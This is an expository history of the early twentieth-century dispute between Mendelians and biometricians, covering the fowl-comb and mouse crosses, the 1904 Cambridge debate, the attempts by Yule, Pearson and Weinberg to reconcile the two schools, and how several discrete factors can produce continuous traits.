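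Over the next few years they found a better explanation with Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge zoologist who became Bateson's partner in 1904. Several separate factors can affect the same trait, as Mendel had supposed for his beans. Cambridge Digital Library credits the three with discovering complementation, in which each parent supplies a factor that the other lacks.

Fowl combs are the easiest case to follow. Rose and pea combs are each dominant over the plain single comb. But when Bateson and Punnett crossed rose-combed birds with pea-combed ones, the hybrids had a new form, the walnut comb, and the next generation had walnut, rose, pea and single combs. Suppose that one factor has a dominant allele R, which makes a rose comb, that another has a dominant allele P, which makes a pea comb, and that a bird with both has a walnut comb. The rose parent is then RRpp, the pea parent rrPP, and every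 hybrid RrPp. Three-quarters of the hybrids' offspring carry at least one R and, independently, three-quarters carry at least one P:

| | With P (3/4) | Without P (1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| **With R (3/4)** | 9/16 walnut | 3/16 rose |
| **Without R (1/4)** | 3/16 pea | 1/16 single |

The ratio is the same 9:3:3:1 as in the thorn-apples, but here the four classes are forms of one trait. One chick in 16 has a single comb, although neither of the original parents had one.

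Crossing two white varieties of sweet pea produced purple hybrids, whose offspring were coloured and white in an unusual ratio of about 9 to 7. If a flower needs a dominant allele of each of two factors to make any colour, 9/16 of the offspring will be coloured. The other three classes (3/16, 3/16 and 1/16) lack a dominant allele of at least one factor, so the remaining 7/16 will be white.

With enough factors one can fit almost any ratio, so a better test is to predict the result of a cross that nobody has made yet. If a walnut-combed hybrid is RrPp, then mating it with a single-combed bird, rrpp, should give walnut, rose, pea and single chicks in equal numbers. Bateson and Punnett made the cross and got roughly equal numbers of each.

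### Darbishire's mice

In 1902 A. D. Darbishire, a former student of Weldon's, began testing Mendel's laws on mice under Weldon's supervision. He crossed albinos with Japanese waltzing mice, a fawn-and-white breed that runs in circles. Both breeds have pink eyes. The version of Mendelism that Weldon had attacked predicted that the hybrids would look like one parent or the other. Instead, they all had dark eyes, and their coats tended towards the colour of wild mice.

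Shan's *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry* traces Darbishire's opinions through four reports. In the first, Darbishire concluded that the law of dominance did not apply to the hybrids. In the second, he allowed that some results might agree with "some form of Mendelian hypothesis" but did not accept them as proof. The third was less favourable to Mendelism. He found that albinos born to hybrid parents did not behave in every respect like albinos from pure stock, although Mendelian recessives should. In the fourth, in 1904, he summarised all the results without giving a verdict.

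Bateson thought the same mice supported Mendel. About a quarter of the hybrids' offspring were albino, and when Darbishire mated hybrids back to albinos, 111 of the 205 young were albino, where the theory predicts half. Bateson suspected in 1903 that the unexpected dark eyes arose because the two breeds differed in something besides coat colour and albinism, and he was right. In modern terms, albinos lack a working copy of one factor for pigment and the waltzers lack a working copy of another, so each parent supplies the one the other lacks, as with the white sweet peas.

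Hidden factors also account for Darbishire's third report. An albino can carry alleles for any coat colour without showing them, so two albinos with different ancestors may produce different offspring when crossed with coloured mice. Ancestry mattered, as Weldon expected, but only because it affected which alleles an albino was likely to carry.

### The Cambridge meeting of 1904

By 1904 the editor of *Nature* was refusing to print more letters from Weldon and Bateson on the subject. In August the two sides met in Cambridge at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, where Bateson was president of the zoological section. In his presidential address on 18 August, he defended Mendelism and called the statistical approach "a misleading instrument". The next morning Saunders told the section that even the complicated results in stocks came from a simple system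 of segregation. C. C. Hurst, a plant and animal breeder who worked with Bateson, said that his rabbits fitted Mendel's predictions. Darbishire conceded that some of his mouse results seemed to fit them too.

Weldon then opened the discussion. According to a report printed that year, which Shan quotes, he preferred to keep to Galton's and Pearson's descriptions until there were more experiments, rather than adopt a "cumbrous and undemonstrable gametic mechanism". His objection had some merit, because nobody had seen a factor. But Saunders had already used the mechanism to predict what particular plants would produce, which the biometricians could not do with their averages. Bateson replied that only Mendel's hypothesis could connect a mass of facts that had seemed incoherent.

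Towards the end, Pearson proposed a three-year truce, arguing that investigation rather than debate would settle the controversy. He wrote in 1906 that Bateson dramatically held up the volumes of *Biometrika* as evidence of the biometricians' folly, then refused the offer.

Some of the most colourful details of the meeting come from Punnett, who published his memories of it in 1950. He recalled that Bateson's generalship "had won all along the line". Davis describes an exasperated chairman who announced "Let them fight it out!", which also seems to come from Punnett. In the 1904 report, the chairman, Sydney Hickson, merely closes the session by saying that the debate had been of much value. Punnett was Bateson's partner and was writing 46 years later. Shan notes that historians' accounts from the 1970s seem to echo his very closely.

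The two sides still had some dealings with each other. Seven weeks after the debate, Weldon (1904), in *Referee's report by Walter Frank Raphael Weldon, on a paper*, recommended that the Royal Society publish new work by Bateson, Saunders and Punnett. Darbishire later wrote essays arguing that Mendelism and biometry were compatible.

### Chestnut horses

The last dispute between Weldon and the Mendelians was about racehorses. In 1905 Hurst claimed that a chestnut coat is recessive to bay and brown. If so, chestnut parents carry only chestnut alleles, and two of them can never have a bay or brown foal. Galton had already published a table in which 68 matings between chestnuts produced only chestnut offspring, but, as Pearson notes in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Galton did not comment on it.

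Weldon searched the studbook, the official register of thoroughbreds, and found several chestnut pairs with bay or brown foals. Hurst replied that the entries must be wrong. OMIA's *Coat colour, extension in Equus caballus (domestic horse)*, an entry in a database of inherited traits in animals, quotes a later geneticist's account of what followed. Bateson, who had submitted Hurst's paper to the Royal Society, withdrew it and went through the studbooks himself. He decided that Hurst was right and resubmitted it. The Society heard the paper on 18 January 1906 and had a lively discussion. Weldon published a note defending his exceptions.

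Hurst's defence was risky, because anyone can save a rule by treating its exceptions as clerical errors. The studbook could not settle the question, since a few wrong entries would look just like genuine exceptions. Later evidence favoured Hurst. Sturtevant (1912), in *A critical examination of recent studies on colour inheritance in horses*, thought it probable that chestnut always breeds true. In 1996, as OMIA reports, Marklund and colleagues traced chestnut coats in 12 breeds to a change in one gene, which codes for a receptor that pigment cells use to make black or brown pigment. A chestnut horse has no working copy of this gene, so two chestnut parents have none to pass on.

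Weldon died that spring, about three months after the Royal Society heard Hurst's paper. Davis reports that Pearson and many others who knew Weldon blamed his death partly on overwork, and that Weldon's obituary in the *New York Times* recalled the heated debate at Cambridge. The biometricians had no other zoologist of his standing to argue with Bateson about crosses, and the public quarrel soon faded.

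## Were the two theories incompatible, and why did early attempts to join them fail?

Weldon's death quietened the dispute, but nobody had settled whether biologists needed to choose between the two sets of laws. Part of the trouble was that the biometricians and the Mendelians had argued over at least five questions as if they were one:

- Is heritable variation continuous?
- Do ancestors beyond the parents matter?
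- Are germ cells pure, so that each carries only one of a hybrid's two alleles?
- Does evolution move by small steps or large ones?
- Should science describe regularities or look for the mechanisms behind them?

Pearson tended to answer one way and Bateson the other. Most of their answers can be combined, though a few cannot.

### Which answers conflict?

Continuous variation is compatible with pure germ cells, because a trait that varies smoothly may depend on several factors, each of which segregates cleanly. The two would conflict only if the germ cells themselves varied by fine gradations. Bateson and Saunders took this possibility seriously in their 1902 report. They also considered hybrids whose germ cells are mostly pure with a few intermediates, and hybrids whose germ cells all carry the mixed character undivided. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by measuring people's heights,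 since any of them could produce a smooth range. They can do so with breeding experiments, but only for traits that fall into recognisable classes. Each school's best evidence therefore came from traits that were of little use for testing the other's theory.

Galton's law gave every ancestor a fixed average share in the child, which conflicts with the Mendelian idea of pure germ cells. In their report, reprinted by Queen's University, Bateson and Saunders called the two conceptions "quite irreconcilable". They also saw that a breeder could easily mistake one for the other. Suppose that hybrids between a pure hairy and a pure smooth line mate with each other. Under Galton's law, the parents, both hairy, account for half of the child's heritage. The remoter ancestors account for the other half, and because half of them are hairy, they add another quarter. Galton's law therefore predicts 3/4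 hairy offspring, as Mendel's does.

Bateson and Saunders thought that crossing a hybrid with a recessive would also give the same result under both laws, and that the test was to cross a hybrid with a pure dominant. In fact both crosses separate the laws if one uses the weights that Galton applied to his hounds. Saunders's campions, from the same report, can serve as the test:

| Cross | Hairy offspring on Mendel's theory | Hairy offspring with Galton's weights | Saunders's count |
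|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid × hybrid | 3/4 | 3/4 | About 76% |
| Hybrid × smooth | 1/2 | 3/8 | 447 of 880 |
| Hybrid × hairy | All | 7/8 | 41 of 41 |

Galton's weights predict 330 hairy plants in the middle row, far below the 447 that Saunders counted. In the bottom row, all 41 plants were hairy, which would happen by chance only about once in 240 trials if the weights were right. The law of ancestral heredity was wrong as a universal rule with fixed shares. Pearson could have answered that this was not his law, because in 1900 he had proposed a separate formula for traits that do not blend.

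The two sides also had a real disagreement about whether evolution proceeds by small or large steps, though neither theory of heredity settles the question. Shan quotes Pearson in 1908 still insisting that the main course of evolution had not gone "by leaps". Bateson and Saunders argued that if two alleles pass through a hybrid without mixing, one of them must have come into existence suddenly. This is a fair inference about the allele, but selection could still build a large difference out of many alleles with small effects, much as Darwin supposed.

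The two sides disagreed about what a theory of heredity should provide. In 1898, Pearson wrote that Galton's law or his own modification of it, if substantially correct, would "embrace the whole theory of heredity". A biologist who believed this did not need an account of germ cells. But an equation for predicting offspring and an account of what germ cells carry can both be true, and Weldon wanted both. His unfinished book gave the student of heredity two aims: to measure how strongly relatives resemble each other, and to learn what process in the germ cells and the embryo produces the resemblance. He remarked that few had tried to connect these aims because different people generally pursued them by different methods.

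Pearson calculated what the Mendelian mechanism implied for populations and objected that the numbers were wrong. This suggests that his philosophy does not explain his resistance to Mendel. *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics* likewise warns against reading too much into his philosophical book *The Grammar of Science*, which grew out of lectures he wrote at 34, before most of his statistical work and his later calculations on Mendelism.

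### Three proposals in 1902

Bateson and Saunders made the earliest of these proposals while discussing blended inheritance. They wrote that human stature must depend on more than one pair of alleles, and thought that even four or five pairs might give "so near an approach to a continuous curve" that nobody would suspect the pure elements underneath. Five pairs allow 243 different combinations, and differences in upbringing would blur the boundaries between them. Bateson and Saunders also suggested that Galton's law might describe groups of cases that were in fact Mendelian.

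This was much of the eventual answer, and it came from the biometricians' chief opponents. But Bateson and Saunders added that the germ cells might really vary continuously in such cases, and advised suspending judgment. They also didn't calculate how strongly a tall father's sons should resemble him, so no one could compare their suggestion with Pearson's measurements.

In October 1902 Hugh Richardson proposed in a letter to *Nature* that Galton's and Mendel's ideas might both be true, like the laws of Boyle and Charles. Boyle's law relates the volume of a gas to its pressure, and Charles's law relates it to temperature. The two laws are compatible and a single equation covers both, but Richardson had no such equation for heredity.

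Yule's paper appeared a month later and went much further. He agreed with Bateson that segregation might hold very widely, but thought that many of Bateson's conclusions came from misreading Galton and Pearson. Mendel had studied hybrids that fertilise themselves, but Yule wanted to know what would happen if two races crossed freely, as people and most animals do. He found that the hybrids' descendants settle into a stable ratio of three dominants to one recessive (Walton, Aylward and colleagues, 2025, *The History of the Panmictic Population Concept and Its Legacy*). The ratio is stable because a population of 1 AA : 2 Aa : 1 aa makes germ cells that are again half A and half a.

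In such a population, a breeder who sees only the outward trait has good reason to ask about grandparents. Take two hairy campions at random. Two-thirds of the hairy plants are hybrids, so the chance that both are hybrids is 4/9. A quarter of the offspring of two hybrids are smooth, and no other hairy pair has any smooth offspring, so the expected proportion is 1/9. But what the breeder knows of the grandparents changes this figure:

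| What the breeder knows | Expected smooth offspring |
|---|---|
| Both parents are hairy, and each had a smooth parent | 1/4 |
| Both parents are hairy | 1/9 |
| Both parents and all four grandparents are hairy | 1/16 |

The grandparents have no direct influence on the offspring. They help the breeder predict it only because a hairy parent's appearance does not reveal which alleles it carries, and its pedigree gives a clue. Ancestry can therefore matter for prediction even when every germ cell is pure.

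Yule took the law of ancestral heredity to mean that the more one knows about the ancestors, the more exactly one can predict the average offspring. He concluded that, on this reading, Mendel's laws lead to a special case of the ancestral law, and the two are "perfectly consistent the one with the other". He thought the value of Mendel's work lay in showing a process that might produce the ancestral law.

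Yule had shown that the two sides need not disagree about ancestors, but only by weakening the ancestral law. His version left out the geometric weights that had made the law precise, and he admitted "with regret" that he could not include Galton's and Pearson's particular formulas. Almost any theory in which parents' appearance is an imperfect guide to what they transmit would satisfy this weaker version. Yule also wrote that Mendel's laws would cease to hold if dominance failed, while the ancestral law would still apply. This repeated Weldon's mistake of treating dominance as essential to Mendel's theory.

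### Pearson's calculation

Pearson took up the problem in *On a Generalised Theory of Alternative Inheritance*. One of the Royal Society's referees, the mathematician Percy MacMahon, complained of antiquated notation and recommended publication in another journal (*Referee's report by Percy Alexander MacMahon*, 1903). The Society still published the paper in its *Philosophical Transactions* in 1904.

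Pearson imagined a trait governed by many factors with equal effects. One allele of each factor was completely dominant. The population came from a cross between a pure dominant and a pure recessive line, followed by random mating. An individual's trait depended on how many of its factors had two recessive alleles. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, later included the central calculation as an exercise in finding the correlation between the number of such recessive pairs in a parent and in its offspring.

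If mating is random, dominance is complete and the two alleles of each factor are equally common, the expected correlation between parent and offspring is 1/3, however many factors there are. For siblings it is 5/12, or about 0.42. Complete dominance lowers these correlations because a heterozygote looks like a pure dominant but can pass on the recessive allele.

Pearson compared his result with the measurements and noted that the observed parental correlation was "markedly greater than 1/3, nearer to 0.45 to 0.5" (quoted in Hill, 2018, *Contributions to quantitative genetic models by Yule and by Weinberg*). It also varied slightly between traits and did not seem to be quite the same in every species. His model could not account for this variation because it gave a single figure for each kind of relative, regardless of the number of factors.

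Pearson's older data would have led him to a different verdict:

| | Parent and child | Siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's Mendelian model | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Galton's heights, as Pearson reworked them | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Pearson's later averages | 0.51 | 0.53 |

If Pearson had made the calculation in 1898, he might have announced that Mendel's factors explained human height. The model would have matched Galton's correlations only by accident, because both were too low. By 1904 Pearson had better measurements, and he was right to reject this particular model.

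Pearson was wrong to draw a wider conclusion from this result. As Hill points out, his model assumed complete dominance and no environmental variation, so its failure does not rule out Mendelian inheritance of continuous traits. Adding random differences in upbringing would not have helped, because they make relatives less alike and would have pushed the predicted correlation below 1/3. Complete dominance was the more obvious assumption to change, since Weldon had gathered many cases of incomplete dominance in Pearson's own journal.

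Still, Pearson's paper, unlike Yule's, turned the argument over compatibility into a comparison of numbers, and anyone who disagreed with him could now change an assumption and calculate again.

### Darbishire's peace and Yule's two pages

Darbishire, who had bred the disputed mice, tried to end the quarrel by arguing that the two theories described different things and so did not conflict. In an essay of 1905 on their "supposed antagonism", and another in 1906, he argued that Mendelism was true of individual units and biometry of masses of units. Mendelians explained heredity by picturing how germ cells represent an organism's traits, while biometricians stated the proportions in which ancestral traits reappear in a population.

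Darbishire also wrote a fable about the Cambridge meeting of 1904, which Shan quotes at length. The life-measurers and the priest-followers each declare that they are right and the others wrong. A young man named Petúrcha, who stands for Darbishire, says "Both may be right" and pleases nobody.

Darbishire was right that an equation for populations and a theory of germ cells need not compete. But they are less independent than he suggested, because a population is made up of the individuals that Mendel's theory describes. A claim about what each parent transmits has consequences for how closely parents and children resemble each other across a population. If those consequences are false, the claim or an accompanying assumption is wrong. Pearson had understood this in 1904. Darbishire could encourage civility through his essays, but he could not rebut Pearson's figure of 1/3 without a calculation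 of his own, and he supplied none.

Yule answered this objection in 1906, in a short note for the international conference at which Bateson publicly proposed the name "genetics". Yule dropped the assumption of complete dominance and found that if the heterozygote falls exactly midway between the two pure types, the correlation between parent and child rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Mendelian inheritance could then account for the observed values of 0.45 to 0.5.

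Yule also considered the environment. If it adds variation that parents and children do not share, the correlation falls below 1/2. Dominance lowers it too. If the environment accounts for a tenth of the variance and there is no dominance, the correlation is 0.45. But it is also 0.45 if the environment has no effect, the alleles are equally common, and the heterozygote lies a little less than halfway from the midpoint between the two homozygotes to the dominant type. Yule saw that no one could distinguish between these explanations using a parental correlation.

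The note therefore removed Pearson's objection without proving that height was Mendelian. Yule claimed only that the theory was "much more flexible than would appear from Professor Pearson's work". A critic could reply that it was now too flexible, since some mixture of dominance and environment would fit almost any parental correlation up to 1/2. To make a stronger case, someone needed to predict the correlations for several kinds of relatives at once and use the differences between them to separate the effects of dominance and environment. Hill says that Yule's model became the basis of later ones but that his contribution has largely been ignored.

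### A doctor in Stuttgart

Wilhelm Weinberg, a gynaecologist in Stuttgart, came closer to a full theory than anyone else before Fisher. In 1908 he showed that under random mating the proportions of the three genetic types stay constant from one generation to the next, whatever the frequencies of the alleles. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy independently published the same result that year. Pearson had already shown it for populations descended from a single cross, as Weinberg acknowledged.

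Weinberg then published two long papers on the resemblance between relatives in 1909 and a summary with further results in 1910. According to Hill, Weinberg gave formulas for the variation due to one factor and to several, and his models covered Yule's cases, though he did not mention Yule. He recognised that factors might modify each other's effects but gave no specific formulas for how this would change the correlations.

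Weinberg's most important addition was the shared environment. Yule had considered environmental effects that make relatives less alike. Weinberg pointed out that relatives often live in similar conditions, which make them more alike and so can be mistaken for heredity. This gave him another answer to Pearson. If dominance is complete, heredity alone gives a parental correlation of 1/3. But if conditions that parent and child fully share account for 17.5 per cent of the variance, and heredity for the rest, the correlation is 0.45. Weinberg concluded that dominance had never been the real obstacle between Pearson and the experimenters. He blamed the biometricians for paying too little attention to the environment and expecting too much of statistics, which he thought could supplement breeding experiments but not replace them.

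Hardly anyone noticed Weinberg's work. His 1908 paper appeared in a provincial natural history journal, and geneticists referred to "Hardy's law" until 1943, when Curt Stern drew attention to Weinberg's version. His later papers were in German and hard to follow, and Hill finds the 1910 paper difficult even in English translation. Weinberg also did little to promote his work. He knew Hardy's paper and Pearson's work but presumably never wrote to either man about his own. Hill presumes Fisher was unaware of Weinberg too.

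Pearson, meanwhile, had revised his position. In 1909 he repeated his analysis of a Mendelian population, this time comparing relatives' alleles instead of their visible traits. Under random mating, the correlation is 1/2 between parent and child, 1/4 between grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 one generation further back. These values fall geometrically, as a biometrician would expect, and the parent-child correlation is close to the one he had measured. If visible traits followed the alleles closely, with little dominance, a Mendelian population would look much like those the biometricians had described.

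When a trait follows the alleles exactly, a breeder who knows both parents' traits cannot predict the child's any better by looking further back in the pedigree. A grandparent still has a correlation of 1/4 with the child, but only because both resemble the parent between them. Grandparents need a separate weight in the prediction when dominance or environment makes the parents' appearance misleading. The ancestral law in its original form gave every generation a separate weight, so it depended on the complications that Pearson's new calculation left out.

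Pearson did not become a Mendelian. In his note on skin colour of the same year, he sided with those who wished to hold final judgment "in suspense". He wrote that even where segregation was complete, the results did not always follow the simple Mendelian ratios. By then he accepted that the mathematics could be reconciled, but still doubted that Mendel's theory held for most inherited traits.

### Why did it take until 1918?

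The most familiar explanation is personal. The historian William Provine, whose 1971 book brought the controversy to wide attention, emphasised the clashes between strong personalities. Davis traces how playful argument in letters to *Nature* turned into bitter antagonism. During the quarrel over garden flowers, Weldon accused Bateson of "want of care in consulting and quoting authorities", and Bateson promised readers that they would learn the grounds for the charge "not perhaps without astonishment". Given this hostility, the two sides were unlikely to welcome a former assistant of Pearson's explaining that they had misunderstood each other.

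But hostility explains only part of the delay. Pearson disliked Bateson's attacks as much as anyone and still worked through a Mendelian model in 1904. The quarrel was at its worst for about four years, and Fisher's paper appeared 12 years after Weldon's death. Weinberg had no part in the feud, and language and obscurity are enough to explain why his work was neglected.

Donald MacKenzie and Barry Barnes looked for social causes of the dispute, and in 1975 they first argued that the two theories were tied to the politics of the people who held them. Pearson was a socialist and a eugenicist who wanted the state to encourage births in the professional middle class and discourage them among the poor. A science that predicted gradual change in whole populations suited this programme. Bateson had conservative tastes and distrusted such planning, which may be partly why discontinuity in nature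 appealed to him. MacKenzie's chapter *Sociobiologies in Competition* (1981) examines how far such uses of biology kept the dispute going, as well as social divisions within science.

Those divisions within science probably did matter. Few breeders could check Pearson's algebra, and Pearson had no crosses of his own to set against Bateson's. The political argument is weaker. Robert Olby replied that even if it works for Pearson and Bateson, it is not obvious how it explains the earlier quarrel between Weldon and Bateson, who were both zoologists from Cambridge and had been friends. A commitment to eugenics did not decide which theory a scientist preferred, either. Charles Davenport, an American who helped to edit *Biometrika* in its first years, became a leading Mendelian and a leading eugenicist. Fisher, also an enthusiastic eugenicist, built his theory on Mendel's factors.

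Other historians have used the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea of paradigms to describe Mendelism and biometry as rivals, each with its own standards and problems. Shan objects that neither school had a settled, shared doctrine in the early 1900s, and that Yule, Darbishire and Weldon do not fit neatly into either. The 1904 paper also counts against any strong version of this view. If the two theories had been too different to compare, Pearson could not have derived a biometric correlation from Mendelian assumptions, and Yule could not have corrected him by changing one of them.

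James Tabery takes the scientific arguments more seriously. He argues that Yule's 1902 paper reduced Mendelism to biometry rather than synthesizing the two, and that both sides had good reasons not to endorse it. Yule was asking Bateson to treat Mendel's laws as a special case of a law that, in its best-known form, had failed with Saunders's campions. Pearson would have had to give up the exact formulas he had spent years on for the much vaguer statement that ancestors help with prediction. Yule also had not shown that Mendelian factors would produce the correlations Pearson was measuring.

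This explains the years up to 1906 better than anger or politics does, because Pearson's figure of 1/3 was a serious objection that nobody answered in print until Yule's second paper. This explanation works less well for the decade that followed, because by 1910 Yule had shown that the parental correlation could be 1/2, Pearson had found the same value for alleles, and Weinberg had brought in several factors and the environment.

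Neither side had much reason to pursue a combined theory. The Mendelians were getting clear results from combs, coats and flowers, and a theory of height that could not identify any individual factor gave them no new crosses to make. The biometricians could already describe their correlations without Mendel. Yule himself warned that the parental correlation alone could not separate the effects of dominance from those of the environment. To make the combined theory useful, someone who cared about both kinds of evidence and could do the mathematics had to work out what else the correlations could reveal.

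## How can discrete factors produce a continuous trait?

Bateson and Saunders guessed in 1902 that four or five pairs of alleles could make human height look continuous, but they did not work out the proportions. Suppose a population has an average height of 170 cm, and each factor for height has two equally common alleles. The "plus" allele adds a fixed amount to a person's height, and the other adds nothing. There is no dominance, and the effects of different factors add up.

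With one factor and random mating, a quarter of people have no plus alleles, half have one and a quarter have two. This is Mendel's 1:2:1 ratio, and it gives three heights. With a second factor, inherited independently, a person can have two plus alleles by having both at the first factor (a chance of 1/4 × 1/4), both at the second (another 1/16), or one at each (1/2 × 1/2). These chances add up to 6/16, and the proportions become 1:4:6:4:1. A third factor gives 1:6:15:20:15:6:1. In general, n factors give 2n + 1 classes, in the same proportions as the number of heads in 2n tosses of a fair coin.

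If every new factor affected height as much as the first, heights would vary more as factors were added. To make the comparison fair, we fix the standard deviation of height at 6 cm. The number of plus alleles has a variance of n/2 for n factors, so each plus allele must add 6/√(n/2) cm, which shrinks as n grows.

| Factors | Classes | Step between classes | Share in the middle class | Share in the tallest class |
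|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.5 cm | 50% | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.9 cm | 31% | 1 in 64 |
| 10 | 21 | 2.7 cm | 18% | 1 in 1,048,576 |

Even with ten factors, perfect measurements would still show steps of 2.7 cm. But diet and illness also affect height. If they shift each person up or down by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of half a step, or 1.3 cm, neighbouring classes overlap so much that the remaining ripples are less than 2 per cent of the height of the curve. Differences in boot heels might have caused some of this blurring in Pearson's family measurements.

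With n factors, the environment needs to supply only 1/(2n + 1) of the total variance to hide the steps this well. That share is about 5 per cent with ten factors, 9 per cent with five and 14 per cent with three, which supports Bateson and Saunders's guess.

### The central limit theorem

The proportions also approach the normal curve. With ten factors, 2.1 per cent of people have 15 or more of the 20 possible plus alleles, close to the 2.2 per cent expected from a normal curve with the same average and spread. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random contributions is approximately normal, whatever their individual distributions, as long as none of them accounts for much of the total variance.

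Galton's quincunx is a physical model of this. Lead shot falls through rows of pins on a board and collects in slots at the bottom. Each pin sends the shot left or right. With 20 rows of pins, the shot fills 21 slots in the same proportions that ten factors produce. Porter (2019), in *Heredity and Statistics Before Fisher*, notes that Galton already treated heredity as a sum of error curves, much as Fisher later did with variances.

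One can measure how close the sum is to normal by its kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. With one factor, the number of plus alleles differs from its average by −1, 0 or 1, with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average square and the average fourth power are both 1/2, so the kurtosis is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2. With n factors, the average fourth power is n/2 + 3n(n − 1)/4 and the squared variance is n²/4, so

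kurtosis = 2/n + 3(n − 1)/n = 3 − 1/n

The shortfall from the normal value is exactly 1/n. Three factors give a kurtosis of 2.67 and ten give 2.9.

The theorem still applies when the factors have unequal effects, as long as there are many factors and no single effect is too large. It also applies when the factors show dominance. With three completely dominant factors of equal effect, the classes occur in a lopsided 27:27:9:1 ratio, but the distribution becomes more symmetrical as the number of factors grows.

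A single factor with a large enough effect splits the distribution into separate groups. Mendel's peas fell into two groups because one factor changed their height by about five feet, far more than all the other influences on height together. The factors must also be roughly independent. If the plus alleles of all ten factors always passed from parent to child together, they would act as one large factor, and the population would fall into three classes in the ratio 1:2:1.

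### One curve, many causes

The sum is normal whatever its parts look like, so a biologist can learn very little about the parts from the shape of the curve. Galton had explained the same curve by adding up more than a hundred bones and cartilages. The curve would also arise if each ancestor supplied a continuously varying amount of some hereditary fluid.

Kurtosis is little help in detecting discrete factors. Pearson had 1,078 pairs of fathers and sons. In a sample of that size from an exactly normal population, the kurtosis typically differs from 3 by about 0.15 by chance, which is more than ten factors would lower it. Environmental variation makes their effect on the kurtosis even smaller. A low kurtosis also would not prove that the causes were discrete, since many continuous distributions have one too.

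Edward East, a plant geneticist at Harvard, gave an example that matches the three-factor case above in *A Mendelian Interpretation of Variation That Is Apparently Continuous* (1910). He considered the number of rows of kernels on a maize cob. Suppose that every plant has at least eight rows and that each plus allele of three factors adds two more. A pure 20-row plant crossed with a pure 8-row plant gives hybrids with 14 rows. When these hybrids self-fertilise, their offspring have 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20 rows, in the ratio 1:6:15:20:15:6:1. Plants with the same number of rows can carry different alleles, and breeding from them can reveal the difference.

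The 14-row plants in that second generation look alike but differ in what they pass on. Some are AaBbCc, and their offspring will again span all seven classes. Others are AABbcc or similar, and their offspring will fall into only three. None of them breeds true, because three plus alleles cannot form complete pairs. East remarked that this was awkward for biometricians who took the most common class to be the type of the race, since its plants were the least likely to produce offspring like themselves.

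East's maize did not follow his scheme very closely. Crosses between 12-row and 8-row races should have given 10-row hybrids, but most had 12 rows. East called the scheme a suggestion towards a working hypothesis. Better evidence came from traits that were easier to analyse.

### Johannsen's beans

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen found a way to separate heritable from non-heritable variation within a smooth curve. *William Johannsen and the Genotype Concept* (Churchill, 1974) describes how Johannsen collected about 5,000 seeds of the self-fertilising princess bean in the autumn of 1900. The next spring he planted 287 of them, including the 25 lightest, the 25 heaviest and 100 of average weight. The weights of their offspring formed regular curves and showed Galton's regression.

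In 1902 Johannsen planted all the seeds from 19 of the resulting plants and kept the descendants of each plant separate, as a "pure line". The lines differed in average weight, but within a line, heavy and light beans produced offspring of practically the same average weight. *An Overview of Quantitative Genetics* (2022) plots some of his lines, and the regression of offspring on parents is flat in each.

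Long self-fertilisation had left each line with two identical alleles of nearly every factor, so the differences within a line came from the environment rather than from segregation. According to the teaching site LON-CAPA, one environmental influence is the position of the pod on the plant, which affects how much nourishment the seeds get. The mixed stock showed regression because a heavy bean usually owed its weight partly to its line and partly to good growing conditions, and it passed on only the effect of its line.

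Johannsen later named this distinction, calling what an organism inherits its genotype and what an observer can measure its phenotype, although Churchill points out that he first used "phenotype" for the average type of a population. Johannsen liked to demonstrate that several different lines, each with a bell-shaped curve, could combine to form a single bell-shaped curve. A group with such a curve might therefore be a single biological type, but "by no means does it need to be".

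Pearson dismissed Johannsen's bean experiment as statistically incompetent, and Yule replied that Pearson had misunderstood it. The results were also awkward for the Mendelians, who, Bernardo notes, had taken the lack of distinct classes as a sign that continuous traits were not inherited at all. Johannsen's beans varied along one continuous curve, yet some of the differences were inherited and others were not. But he had only let the beans fertilise themselves, and without crosses between lines he could not show that the inherited differences were due to Mendelian factors.

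He also wrongly concluded that selection could never push a trait beyond the range already present in a population. In the ten-factor example, when both alleles are equally common, only about one person in a million has all 20 plus alleles, so a population of several thousand will probably contain nobody of that height. If selection raises the frequency of each plus allele to 0.9, the proportion becomes 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Selection can therefore produce new types from alleles already present. *An Overview of Quantitative Genetics* reports that Payne did this with fruit-fly bristles in 1918.

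### Red wheat and yellow maize

*A century of Hereditas* traces Herman Nilsson-Ehle's career from 1900, when he joined the plant-breeding station at Svalöf in southern Sweden, to the 1909 thesis on oats and wheat that established his reputation. In most of his crosses between red-seeded and white-seeded wheat, the second generation had three red plants for every white one. An old red variety from northern Sweden gave a different result, and he concluded that it had three independent factors, any one of which could make the seeds red. As with Mendel's beans, three factors should give 63 red plants for every white one.

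East's summary shows that none of the 78 second-generation plants was white, although later accounts often report a counted ratio of 63:1. If the theory were right, a sample of that size would contain no white plants about 29 per cent of the time, so the result is consistent with the theory. It is only weak support, though, since a larger number of factors would also have given all red plants.

The real evidence came from the next generation. Nilsson-Ehle grew the offspring of the red plants, which should have differed as follows:

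| Second-generation plant | Expected number in 64 | Its offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Two red alleles of at least one factor | 37 | All red |
| One red allele of each of the three factors | 8 | 63 red : 1 white |
| One red allele of each of two factors only | 12 | 15 red : 1 white |
| One red allele of one factor only | 6 | 3 red : 1 white |
| No red alleles | 1 | All white |

The actual families were so close to these proportions that East was convinced. In *Seedcoat Color and Dormancy in Wheat, Triticum aestivum L*, Freed later crossed other red wheats and again found varieties with three independent genes for red seeds.

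*Plantbreeding at Svalöf*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science on the station's methods, describes how Nilsson-Ehle inferred factors by trial and error. When the colours of his oats did not fit a 3:1 ratio, he put a loose sheet into his field-book, assumed one factor for black and another for grey, wrote out the possible combinations, and compared the result with his counts.

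East had independently found two factors for yellow kernels in maize. One set of crosses gave 3,207 yellow kernels and 227 white, compared with the 3,219 and 215 expected with two factors. Some yellow kernels were darker than others, but the shades blended so gradually that he called his division into light and dark "very arbitrary". Two factors were enough to produce an apparently continuous range of yellows, and only the white kernels were clearly distinct.

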